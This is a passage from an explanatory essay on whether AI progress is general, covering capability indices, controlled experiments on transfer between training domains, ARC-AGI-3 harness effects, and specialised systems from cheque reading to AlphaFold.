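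The organisation combines the scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and it solves a practical problem: old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. If model A took tests 1 and 2 and model B took tests 2 and 3, test 2 links them. The method estimates the ability *c* of every model and the difficulty *d* and steepness *a* of every benchmark together, so that the expected scores fit the actual ones as well as possible. In its simplest form, the expected score is

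1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the steepness is 0.2, a value made up for illustration, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and one 10 points below it should score 12%. The scale is a convention, like setting the average IQ at 100. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

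Estimated ability has risen in a roughly straight line over time, although the method uses no information about release dates or computing power. The index is therefore a useful record of progress, but it is not independent evidence that capability is general, because the formula gives each model a single ability by assumption. The case for using a single number rests on the correlations, as Epoch AI says.

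Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also shows how much the choice of tests matters. It keeps Epoch AI's estimates of how hard each benchmark is but recalculates the models' abilities from the benchmarks in one field, such as software engineering or mathematics. For cybersecurity, it adds benchmarks that the main index leaves out. A laboratory would ideally want such an index for drug discovery, since a model can be strong overall and still be a poor choice for chemistry.

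### Uneven ability profiles

Models can show a strong general factor and still have very uneven abilities compared with people, because the factor reflects only how models differ from one another. The calculation first subtracts the average score on each test, which removes any weakness that all the models share. If every model in the invented table had scored 15 points lower at coding, the correlations and the 82% would be the same.

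LeCun's favourite evidence for unevenness is Moravec's paradox. Computers could do calculus decades ago, but robots still cannot do what any cat can. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this to evolution, which made people and animals so good at the skills they needed to survive that these skills feel easy even when they are hard to compute.

The early language models were uneven in a similar way. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the average model solved 18% of a set of school arithmetic problems but correctly answered about half of the questions on subjects such as medical genetics and clinical knowledge, a profile few people have. The format explains some of the gap, since guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and almost nothing when the model has to produce a number. Gaps like this also close quickly, and the newest models score very high even on ARC-AGI-3.

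Different scores on two benchmarks don't necessarily mean that a model's abilities are uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored lower on multi-step workflows than on operating a computer, but this may only mean that the workflow test is harder. Calling its abilities uneven requires knowing how people score on both tests.

How much unevenness matters depends on what one wants from general AI. Dan Hendrycks and others, quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, define AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". On that definition, a single serious weakness disqualifies a model, no matter how high its average score.

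A laboratory can be less strict. Suppose a project has five steps that must all succeed, and success at one step does not affect the others. An even model succeeds at each step 78% of the time. An uneven model succeeds 95% of the time at four steps and 10% of the time at the fifth, for the same average.

| Chance that the whole project succeeds | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| The model does all five steps | 29% | 8% |
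| Staff do the fifth step and never fail | 37% | 81% |

The uneven model is much worse when it works alone but much better with a little help, because its weakness is in one place and people can do that part of the work. This is an argument against waiting until AI has no weaknesses left, provided the laboratory knows where the weaknesses are and has staff who can do that work.

### Why a general factor does not prove transfer

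The speed claim depends on transfer, meaning that work on other subjects also makes AI better at the laboratory's problem. Correlated scores are not enough to show transfer, because a general factor can appear without it.

Suppose a developer trains four models, each on reading, coding and maths. The first gets 10 units of training in every subject, the second 20, the third 30 and the fourth 40. Each unit adds one point in its own subject and nothing in the others. The correlation between scores in any two subjects is 1, and the general factor accounts for 100% of the variation, even though training in one subject never helped with another.

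Developers do something similar, since larger models usually train on more of everything, including code, mathematics and medicine. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each model family, the first principal component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. They estimated that power as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) times the amount of training text. If the mixture of text stays the same, a model trained on more text has also seen more of every subject. One would therefore expect this result whether general training transfers widely or each subject improves separately.

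Developers also try to improve on many benchmarks at once, because customers look at all of them and rankings include them. If a company buys new practice problems in law, coding and biology in the same year, all three scores will rise. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that a single underlying ability had improved.

Model size alone probably doesn't explain the correlations. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. If size affects the tests only through that factor, a rough calculation suggests that removing the influence of size would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.67. But size is a poor measure of training. The amount and quality of training data may explain a good deal more, though Ilić and Gignac could not get that information for enough models.

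The correlations can also miss transfer that did occur, because they depend only on differences between models. If every model had received the same broad training and differed only in some final specialisation, transfer could have raised all of their scores by the same amount without changing the correlations.

A laboratory studying a disease has good reason to try a model with a high general score, since models that do well on most tests tend to do well on the next one. The score is much weaker evidence that more training on law or poetry will make the model better at finding drugs. To test this, researchers have to change only what a model trains on, then measure its performance on a task it was not trained on.

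## Experiments on whether training in one field helps in another

Researchers can test for transfer by making two copies of a trained model, training only one of them further on maths problems, and giving both a chemistry test. The copies started out identical, so if the one trained on maths does reliably better in chemistry, the extra training must be the reason. Correlations between test scores cannot establish this. In the earlier example, scores in different subjects correlated perfectly, but each of the developer's training units helped only its own subject, so this experiment would have found no transfer.

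A more careful version of the experiment also trains the second copy, for just as long, on something unrelated to maths. Suppose the starting model scores 30 in chemistry, a copy trained on maths scores 36 and a copy trained on trivia questions scores 34. Four of the six extra points then probably come from practice at answering questions, and only two from the maths. Practice can raise the score because a model fresh from pretraining has only learned to continue text, and may fail a test simply by not answering in the required form.

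### Code in pretraining

*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists the usual reasons for expecting training on code to improve other kinds of reasoning: code is logically consistent, builds large structures out of small ones, and is less ambiguous than ordinary language.

An early test, *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), compared three models of the PanGu family. Two, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, were trained only on ordinary text. The third, with 2.6 billion, was trained on both text and code, and it did better on most reasoning tasks, although most of the tasks didn't involve code. Code may not explain the whole difference, because the text-only models came from an earlier project and their training may have differed in other ways.

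Another difficulty is that adding code to the training data changes either the amount of ordinary text or the total amount of training, so *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) runs two kinds of comparison. Suppose a developer has 100 billion words of text. Replacing 20 billion of them with code keeps the total fixed, but if the model gets worse at something, the missing text may be the cause. Adding 20 billion words' worth of code keeps the text fixed, but any improvement may come only from the extra training. The earlier studies the paper reviews disagree. One found that code helped models keep track of the things a text mentions, while another found no benefit on tasks modelled on cognitive psychology. The second study was observational, so it is weaker evidence, but the size of any general benefit from code is still uncertain.

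### Two ways to train on the same maths problems

Maths has become the standard subject for transfer experiments because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 existing models with high maths scores. Most of the models' gains had not carried over to other fields. Gains carried over better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written answers.

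These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same maths problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a stronger model wrote solutions, and the copy learned to reproduce those that reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning, the copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The table gives average scores on groups of tests.

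| Tests | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning without the planning test | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense, factual accuracy | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 as the reinforcement-learning average for other reasoning, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

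Both methods worked for maths. They differed most on everyday tasks (last row). Supervised fine-tuning cut the score by more than half, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting, while reinforcement learning raised it by more than seven points.

The gains in other reasoning are probably smaller than they look. Much of the improvement comes from a single planning test, on which the starting model scored 10.7 and all the trained copies scored at least 65. One copy was trained on short solutions without long reasoning, and its maths average rose by less than five points, to 32.3. It still got the highest score on the planning test, 69.3, so better maths can hardly explain the jump in planning. More likely, the copies had learned to give answers in a form that the test could score. Without the planning test, supervised fine-tuning on maths raised scores in other reasoning by less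 than one point, and reinforcement learning raised them by nearly ten.

Huan and colleagues also propose a transferability index, which divides the relative gain in other fields by the relative gain in maths. The plain scores are a better guide, because dividing by a small gain in maths inflates the index. The copy trained on short solutions hardly improves at maths, so it gets 742 for other reasoning, compared with 80 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

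They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning changing a model less. A model that practises on its own solutions stays close to how it already writes, while one that copies another model's solutions has to adopt a different style. The models' outputs support this, since the reinforcement-learning copy's word choices stayed closer to those of the starting model. Measurements of the networks' internal activity are less clear. On everyday tasks, the activity shifted by almost the same amount after reinforcement learning (36.9 units) as after fine-tuning on long solutions (38.2), yet the first model scored 53.2 and the second 21.1, so the size of the internal change cannot fully explain the difference.

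### Which fields benefit

Showing whether maths is special requires experiments with other fields too. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compiled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables. They drew 3,000 problems from each field and used reinforcement learning to train copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on one field at a time.

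Models improved readily at maths, code and science when trained on some other field, but improved meaningfully at logic, program prediction and tables only when trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to pretraining data, which contains a lot of maths, code and science but few logic grids. If they are right, reinforcement learning in a neighbouring field mostly brings out ability the model gained in pretraining, and a model that gained little has to learn the skill through direct training.

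The pattern held for both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues trained each copy until its scores levelled off, partly to make sure that it had finished learning how to answer. They reported the version of each copy with the best average score on tests across all the fields, so they may have slightly overestimated transfer. They also found that removing problems of unsuitable difficulty improved results in the field the model trained on but reduced transfer to others.

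*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives some support to the idea that such training brings out existing ability. It separates the effect of the practice questions from the effect of how answers are scored. Models that practised on ordinary chat requests, graded by a second model, became nearly as good at maths and code as models that practised on maths, checked by a program. If chat practice does almost as much for maths as maths practice, the model can't be learning much new maths in either case. Gains on open-ended requests, however, required a grading model. With an answer-checking program they soon levelled off, whatever questions the model practised on. These experiments covered single replies without extended reasoning, so they do not apply directly to a model that works on a task for hours.

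Later results agree that transfer works better in some directions than in others, but disagree on which fields gain. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures transfer by a guaranteed minimum accuracy on new problems instead of an ordinary test score. Nine of twelve pairs of fields showed an improvement over the starting model. Maths training helped every other field, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning. But training on the other fields left maths unchanged or made it worse, and training on SQL, the language for querying databases, lowered it by four points. SQL was the most isolated field, since training on other fields never raised its guaranteed accuracy to 13%.

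*When Domains Interact* (2026) trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems each from maths, science, logic and puzzles. Training in other fields interfered more with maths and science than with logic and puzzles. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found that maths and science were the fields that gained from training in others. In both studies, though, training in other fields changed scores in maths and science more than in logic. A laboratory could not safely predict from the names of the fields alone whether scores would rise or fall.

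### Interference and forgetting

The theory of how networks learn explains why training can help one field and harm another. For each adjustable number in a model, backpropagation gives the rate at which the error would rise if that number increased slightly. This list of rates is the gradient, and training moves every number a small step the opposite way. If *g*(A) is the gradient for field A, *g*(B) the gradient for field B and *η* the size of the step, then a step of training on A changes the error in B by about

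−*η* × (*g*(A) · *g*(B)),

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Take a model with only two adjustable numbers, and let the gradients be (3, 1) for maths, (1, 2) for chemistry and (−2, 1) for conversation. For maths and chemistry the sum is 3 + 2 = 5, so a step of maths training also reduces the error in chemistry. For maths and conversation it is −6 + 1 = −5, so the same step makes conversation worse.

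*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses the geometry of gradients to estimate which field will help the others most, and picks the next training problems accordingly. It began with an experiment in which models were trained on 1,000 problems from a single field. The gains in other fields varied widely with the field used for training, and a field that was easy to improve in could still do little for the others.

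*CARE-RL* (2026) measured interference in Qwen3-4B with three kinds of reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores.

| Training | Maths | Chat | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| Maths only | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Chat only | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Instructions only | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |

Each kind of training raised its own score by 7 to 10 points but had little effect on the other two. Only chat training helped in another area, adding two points to instruction following, while the other five effects were practically zero or negative. When the model was trained in stages, its instruction-following score fell from 38.6 after instruction training to 36.9 after a chat stage and 36.7 after a maths stage, a loss of about a fifth of the original gain.

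Huan and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning on maths improved everyday tasks, but here it slightly harmed them. This may be because Huan and colleagues started with a model that had only been through pretraining, so almost any practice at answering questions could have helped. The name of the model in *CARE-RL* suggests that it had already had such practice, in which case the easy gains were no longer available. Interference of this size is also manageable. *CARE-RL* proposes a method for training on all three fields together, and the resulting model scored 62.9, 46.9 and 38.1, about as well in each field as the copy trained on that field alone.

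Training can fail to transfer even within a single field. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) looks at programming, where a failed test proves that a program is wrong but a passed test does not prove that it is right. With a standard form of reinforcement learning, models improved on the collection of problems they had practised on but not on other collections, apparently because they had fitted the quirks of one benchmark. Methods that focus on making wrong answers less likely still produced clear gains on the unfamiliar problems. The paper promotes one of these methods, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, but it is a useful warning that a rising score on one programming benchmark may not even mean better programming.

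Models that work with images show the same mixture. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models in one group of visual tasks, tested them in others, and added up the improvements. Training on cognition tests raised scores in the other groups by a total of 33.1 points, algorithmic tasks by 28.7 and puzzles by 28.6, but geometry by only 17.1. These totals leave out losses, so they overstate the benefit of any training that also does harm. The worst losses occurred when a model had learned a default strategy that worked in its training tasks but was wrong in the new ones. In games with many turns, transfer was even less consistent. Several kinds of practice helped with FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole, but practice on FrozenLake made a model worse at 2048, a game of sliding numbered tiles.

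### Robots

For a laboratory, the most valuable transfer might be from text and images to physical work such as handling samples. A controlled experiment would train one copy of a robot controller on recordings from the laboratory's own robot, and a second copy on the same recordings plus many from robots with different bodies and tasks. Both copies would need the same amount of training, for the same reason as with code and text. If the second copy did better on the laboratory's robot, that would show that the recordings from other robots had helped.

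Anthropic recently tested its general model Claude Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, it scored 64.9%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%. This was not an experiment on whether training in one field helps in another, but Anthropic says in its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that the model is better even at robotics tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained". In a video, it directs real robots that solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture.

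If the claim is right, other training has helped with robots, since 37 points is far more than one would expect from chance. But it is not clear which training helped. Two versions of a commercial model can differ in size, data and method at once, and a model can have trained on tasks very similar to the tested ones, even if it never trained on those exact ones. Transfer to robots is therefore plausible, but the result does not show how large the effect is.

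### Games without instructions

Another way to study generality is to test a model on something nobody could have trained it for, which is what ARC Prize designed its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to do. In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning, so it has to work out what each action does by trying it, guess the goal and then reach it. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows the basic idea, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

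The games contain no words, numbers or everyday pictures, so general knowledge is little help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, describes a test for novelty. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and ARC Prize deliberately made these different from the 25 public ones.

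ARC Prize scores a model on each level by dividing the number of actions needed by people who completed it by the number the model needed, then squaring the result. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it gets 25% for the level, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level counts as zero. A low score can therefore mean that a model finished no levels or that it finished them with many more actions than people needed.

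ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that everybody can. Ten people tried each game, and a game could qualify if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper. In July, ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. By November, models from three developers had scored above 97%.

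### What the harness adds

Astra's two scores come from the same model playing the same games, so the 37-point gap between them is due to the harness software. In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and the rest of its reasoning is discarded after each request. The second harness preserves that reasoning and condenses it when the record gets too long.

Memory made more difference than how long the model reasoned. With its reasoning setting switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness, far above its best result in the standard one. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI preserved Sol's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. Without those settings, Sol had to work out the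 game again at every move.

OpenAI argues that a test should use the same settings as OpenAI's customers. ARC Prize replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a standard set-up without provider-specific features keeps comparisons between models fair. Since September, ARC Prize has reported scores from both set-ups. The higher score seems more relevant to someone choosing a model to work on a disease, because no laboratory would make its model discard its reasoning after each step.

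The result would mean less if the harness contained ideas about how to play. ARC Prize also tested harnesses of that kind, which it asked researchers to write after seeing only three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The success came from the researchers' ideas, which suited some games and not others. Better memory contains no such hints, so Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of what the model can work out for itself.

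By ARC Prize's measure, Astra was also more efficient than people. In the second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But it cost more per game than a human tester. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game plus $5 for each one they completed.

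A model that masters an unfamiliar game in so few moves comes close to the quick learning in Russell's definition. It is harder to tell whether this ability transferred from other training. A developer could generate many similar games and train on them, and ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3, which correctly used those benchmarks' numbering of colours although nobody had mentioned the numbering or the benchmark. A model is unlikely to have memorised answers to the private games, but it may have practised on similar ones. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings. Diseases don't, and a single step in a clinical trial can take months.

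### How far the benefits reach

Of the methods tested under controlled conditions, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has the best record of improving performance in other fields. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, every ten points gained in maths came with a gain of three to four points in science, code and medicine (excluding the planning test) and about three in everyday tasks. In *CARE-RL*, a ten-point gain in maths would correspond to a loss of about one point in the other two fields. Supervised fine-tuning on maths brought almost no gain on Huan and colleagues' reasoning tests and greatly worsened performance on everyday tasks.

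A laboratory is therefore most likely to benefit from other people's general training when its problem resembles something common in pretraining data, such as textbook chemistry or data analysis in a popular programming language. For an unusual measurement or a private database, it will probably need to train on its own examples, as Cheng and colleagues had to for logic and tables. This supports the speed claim for some parts of a research project and weakens it for others.

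All these controlled experiments used models with 2.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, because retraining a leading commercial model with a single change would be extremely expensive. Transfer may be stronger in larger models, which would fit the results on ARC-AGI-3 and RoboDojo. But only the developers have the training records that could show this, and until they publish comparable experiments, outsiders cannot tell how much of the progress comes from transfer and how much from training on more kinds of task.

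## Problems solved by specialised systems, and what that work gave back

Progress can also spread when people reuse a method. Engineers may invent a kind of network for one job, and others may later train the same kind from scratch for a different one. The spillover claim is about such reuse. The evidence for it is historical, and we can use the same history to test strict ordering.

### Reading digits and cheques

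In the late 1980s a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories built a network to read the handwritten digits of American zip codes. This is the project behind Russell's remark that narrow AI hardly exists. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) explain in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* that they chose digits partly because the task was fairly easy, with black and white images, digits that were usually separate, and only ten possible answers. The task also had great practical value. They wanted to show that a network trained with backpropagation could work directly from an image, without elaborate hand-designed preparation.

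The group's handwritten examples were 9,298 digits from mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Contractors for the Postal Service had already found the zip code on each envelope and cut it into digits, which the group scaled to 16 by 16 pixels.

The network's first layer processes the image through a window of 5 by 5 pixels. It multiplies the 25 pixel values by 25 weights and adds a constant, and the result is high when the window contains a particular feature, such as a short stroke. The network uses the same 26 numbers at 576 positions, so it has to learn only 26 numbers instead of 14,976, and it can detect the feature anywhere in the image. Sliding a detector over an image like this is called convolution.

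The first layer has four such detectors. A second layer averages their results over small blocks, so that small shifts or distortions in a digit affect the output less. Two more layers repeat the process with 12 detectors for combinations of features. Ten output units, one for each digit, then give the answer. The network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 adjustable numbers.

After three days of training on a workstation, the network misread 3.4% of the test digits. It got all the printed digits in the test set right, so its error rate on handwriting was about 4.6%. Rejecting the 9% of handwritten digits it classified with the least confidence reduced its errors to 1%. That figure is slightly optimistic, because the group used the test digits to set the cutoff for rejection. About half of the misreadings came from digits that the contractors had separated badly.

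Some of the same researchers then worked on bank cheques. Banks considered an automatic reader worth having once it could read half of their cheques with less than 1% errors and leave the rest to staff. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that first finds the places on a cheque where the amount might be. It cuts the writing there into pieces in every plausible way, and a convolutional network scores each piece as one of 95 characters or as rubbish. The system discards any string of characters that is not a valid amount and picks the best-scoring string that remains.

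The new system read 82% of 646 machine-printed business cheques correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. The previous system also got 1% wrong but rejected 31%. US banks began using the new system in June 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques.

The cheque reader is a counterexample to strict ordering. Banks wanted to automate the work and said what standard a system had to meet, and a specialised system met it decades before anybody claimed to have built general AI. A defender of strict ordering who considers cheques too trivial to count would need a rule for which problems do count. There are other examples too. Russell told McKinsey that one can regard the whole database industry as a branch of logic-based AI, and that systems of this kind run a big part of the economy. That is a generous definition of AI, but the cheque reader would be enough without it.

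### What vision research got from the digits

LeCun and colleagues also explain why their method could spread. Earlier recognition systems usually combined hand-written code that picked out useful features of the image with a general learning program that sorted the results. The hand-written part took most of the effort, and engineers had to redo it for every new problem. A convolutional network learns the features as well, so engineers no longer have to do most of that work. The designers still built in some knowledge, for example that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in another. But these assumptions hold for nearly all images, not just digits.

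The biggest return came in 2012, in a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories such as breeds of dog. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their original paper) describes the winning entry, a convolutional network with 60 million adjustable numbers, about 23,000 times as many as the digit reader. The correct category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most vision researchers had assumed that such a program would need careful design by hand.

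Earlier work deserves some of the credit for the digit project. Le Cun and colleagues compare their network to the Neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima and Sei Miyake described in 1982 and which had a similar layered design. They also note that others described weight sharing in 1986. Their contribution was to combine these ideas with backpropagation and make the result work on real mail.

The return also took 23 years. Krizhevsky and colleagues think the deep networks of the 1980s failed because they needed far more labelled data and computing power. The data later came from 15 million labelled web photographs and the computing power from fast graphics processors, and neither came from work on reading cheques. Russell similarly told Ford that the recent successes in perception were demonstrations of ideas from the late 1980s and early 1990s. The case therefore supports the spillover claim,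 but a laboratory that worked on digits hoping for a quick general advance would have been disappointed.

### Translation and the transformer

The transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, also began with a specific task. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French.

A translator has to know which words belong together. In "The lamp fell off the table because it was crooked", a German translator needs a feminine pronoun if "it" means the lamp and a masculine one if it means the table. The transformer uses a calculation called attention to relate words to each other. For each word, it scores every word in the sentence, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from the words using those weights. If "lamp", "table" and "fell" scored 2, 1 and 0 for "it", and were the only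 words counted, raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total would give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network would then draw mostly on "lamp". Training adjusts how the network calculates the scores.

Nothing in this calculation is specific to translation, and developers have also used it on lines of code, patches of a photograph and parts of a molecule. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the spillover claim, since the general models of 2026 are built on a method that its inventors first showed to work on one application.

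But translation is an unusually broad application. People translate recipes, contracts and medical papers, so a good translation program needs some grasp of almost everything people write about. A method that copes with this should be useful elsewhere, but it would be risky to expect as much from a project on one rare disease.

### Games

Game-playing programs differ greatly in how much they contributed to other AI work. Russell told Ford that Deep Blue was basically a demonstration of algorithms that researchers had designed 30 years earlier, then gradually improved and run on ever faster machines. It reached its goal but added little that other programs could use.

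Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, is a less clear case. A good poker player bluffs with a certain probability, because a player who always bluffs soon gets called and one who never bluffs cannot win with a weak hand. A computer can work out the best probabilities exactly for a pack of only a few cards, but extending the calculation to larger versions of the game took about a decade. The program impressed Russell, but he was not convinced that its techniques would scale further. He also wondered how relevant they were to everyday life, in which people don't seem to randomise their decisions very often.

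AlphaGo contributed more. Go has about 10^170 possible positions. Hassabis and Manyika describe how AlphaGo handled them by learning which moves were plausible and searching only the most promising continuations. After Deep Blue's victory, people predicted that beating the Go champion would take another 100 years. It took 19, but Russell told McKinsey that machines had become almost a billion times faster in that time, so the method alone does not explain the early win.

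The extension to chess and shogi did not greatly surprise Russell. He told Ford that it vindicated the approach of first understanding a class of problems clearly and then designing algorithms for it, and that such algorithms had existed for some time. DeepMind also had an advantage that few applied projects share. The rules of these games are known exactly, so a program can play as many practice games as its developers have the computing power to run, and every game ends with a clear result.

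### From Go to proteins

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that biologists had measured the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Predicting the shape from the sequence alone had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

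This problem also had a test that the winners did not design. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have recently measured but not yet published, so the teams can't look up the answers.

DeepMind first entered in 2018. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, its program used a convolutional network, the same type as the digit reader, to predict the distances between amino acids, then adjusted the shape of the chain to fit those predictions. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, reports that this first AlphaFold gave the best prediction for 25 of 43 proteins, while the next best method did so for only three. But its median error was 6.6 ångströms, and a hydrogen atom is about one ångström across. About six months later, Hassabis concluded that no amount of improvement would make this version accurate enough for biologists, and the team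 started again. For the next six months to a year, the new system was worse than the old one.

AlphaFold 2 starts by looking up the sequences of related proteins. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so positions that vary together are probably close to each other. The network keeps one table for the related sequences and another with an entry for each pair of amino acids, and it updates each table from the other in 48 successive blocks. The pair table has to describe a physically possible shape. For example, if amino acid A is four ångströms from B and B is three from C, then A cannot be more than seven from C. The network therefore updates each pair using the triangles it forms with each of the other amino acids.

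The last part of the network converts the tables into a shape. It starts with all the amino acids at the same point, treats them as unconnected, and moves and rotates them until they form a structure. The result goes back through the whole network several times for refinement.

At the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Rothman writes that it predicted almost two-thirds of the targets about as accurately as the best experiments. It was also accurate outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 chains that biologists published after the training data ended and that had no close match in it. The network also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, so biologists can tell which parts to be careful with.

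The design mixes methods from other fields with parts that make sense only for molecules.

| Part of AlphaFold 2 | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Attention | General methods, especially transformers |
| Hiding parts of the input and learning to fill them in | Language models |
| Learning from the system's own most confident predictions | General machine learning |
| Passing the output through the network again | Related to methods in computer vision |
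| Updating pairs through triangles | New, for protein structures |
| Attention that takes positions in space into account | Adapted for protein structures |
| Measuring errors from the position of each amino acid | New, for protein structures |

Little in this table comes from Go. As Hassabis says, AlphaGo and AlphaFold both learn patterns that narrow down an enormous number of possibilities, but the details differ a great deal. AlphaGo improved by playing and searched through possible moves, while AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that people had already measured and predicts the positions of the atoms directly. DeepMind's work on Go seems to have contributed mainly a team and the confidence to attempt AlphaFold. David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, co-authored the AlphaFold paper.

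Specialists were just as important. John Jumper, who led the second version, had spent three years at a company that built special computers for simulating proteins, then written a doctoral thesis on ways to predict their structure with less computation. Hassabis told Rothman that Jumper was critical to solving the problem.

The project also depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which biologists deposit the structures they measure. Hassabis says the roughly 150,000 structures available, the work of 30 to 40 years, were just about enough. This slow data collection was worth starting early, because AlphaFold would have had much less to learn from if biologists had stopped measuring proteins to wait for better AI.

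### What biology has done with AlphaFold

DeepMind went on to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known, and made the predictions freely available. Rothman, a cell biologist at Yale, wrote in 2023 that every laboratory he knew was using AlphaFold, often in highly speculative ways. He was writing to mark a prize for AlphaFold's inventors. Wide use also does not show how many discoveries AlphaFold led to.

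After the 2020 contest, David Baker of the University of Washington and his colleagues tested related designs before DeepMind had published its method. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* reports accuracy approaching AlphaFold's. The group's predictions also helped solve difficult structures from experimental measurements, and its program could model some groups of proteins from their sequences alone. This shows that the main ideas worked for another group and helped experimenters with work they were already doing.

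None of this is a cure, but it shows that a problem biologists had named decades earlier could be solved without solving general AI first. Much remains to be done, even within biology. Hassabis describes AlphaFold 2's output as a static snapshot. AlphaFold 3 adds interactions between pairs of molecules, but a living cell involves cascades of interactions. He hopes eventually to simulate a complete cell, starting with a simple one such as yeast.

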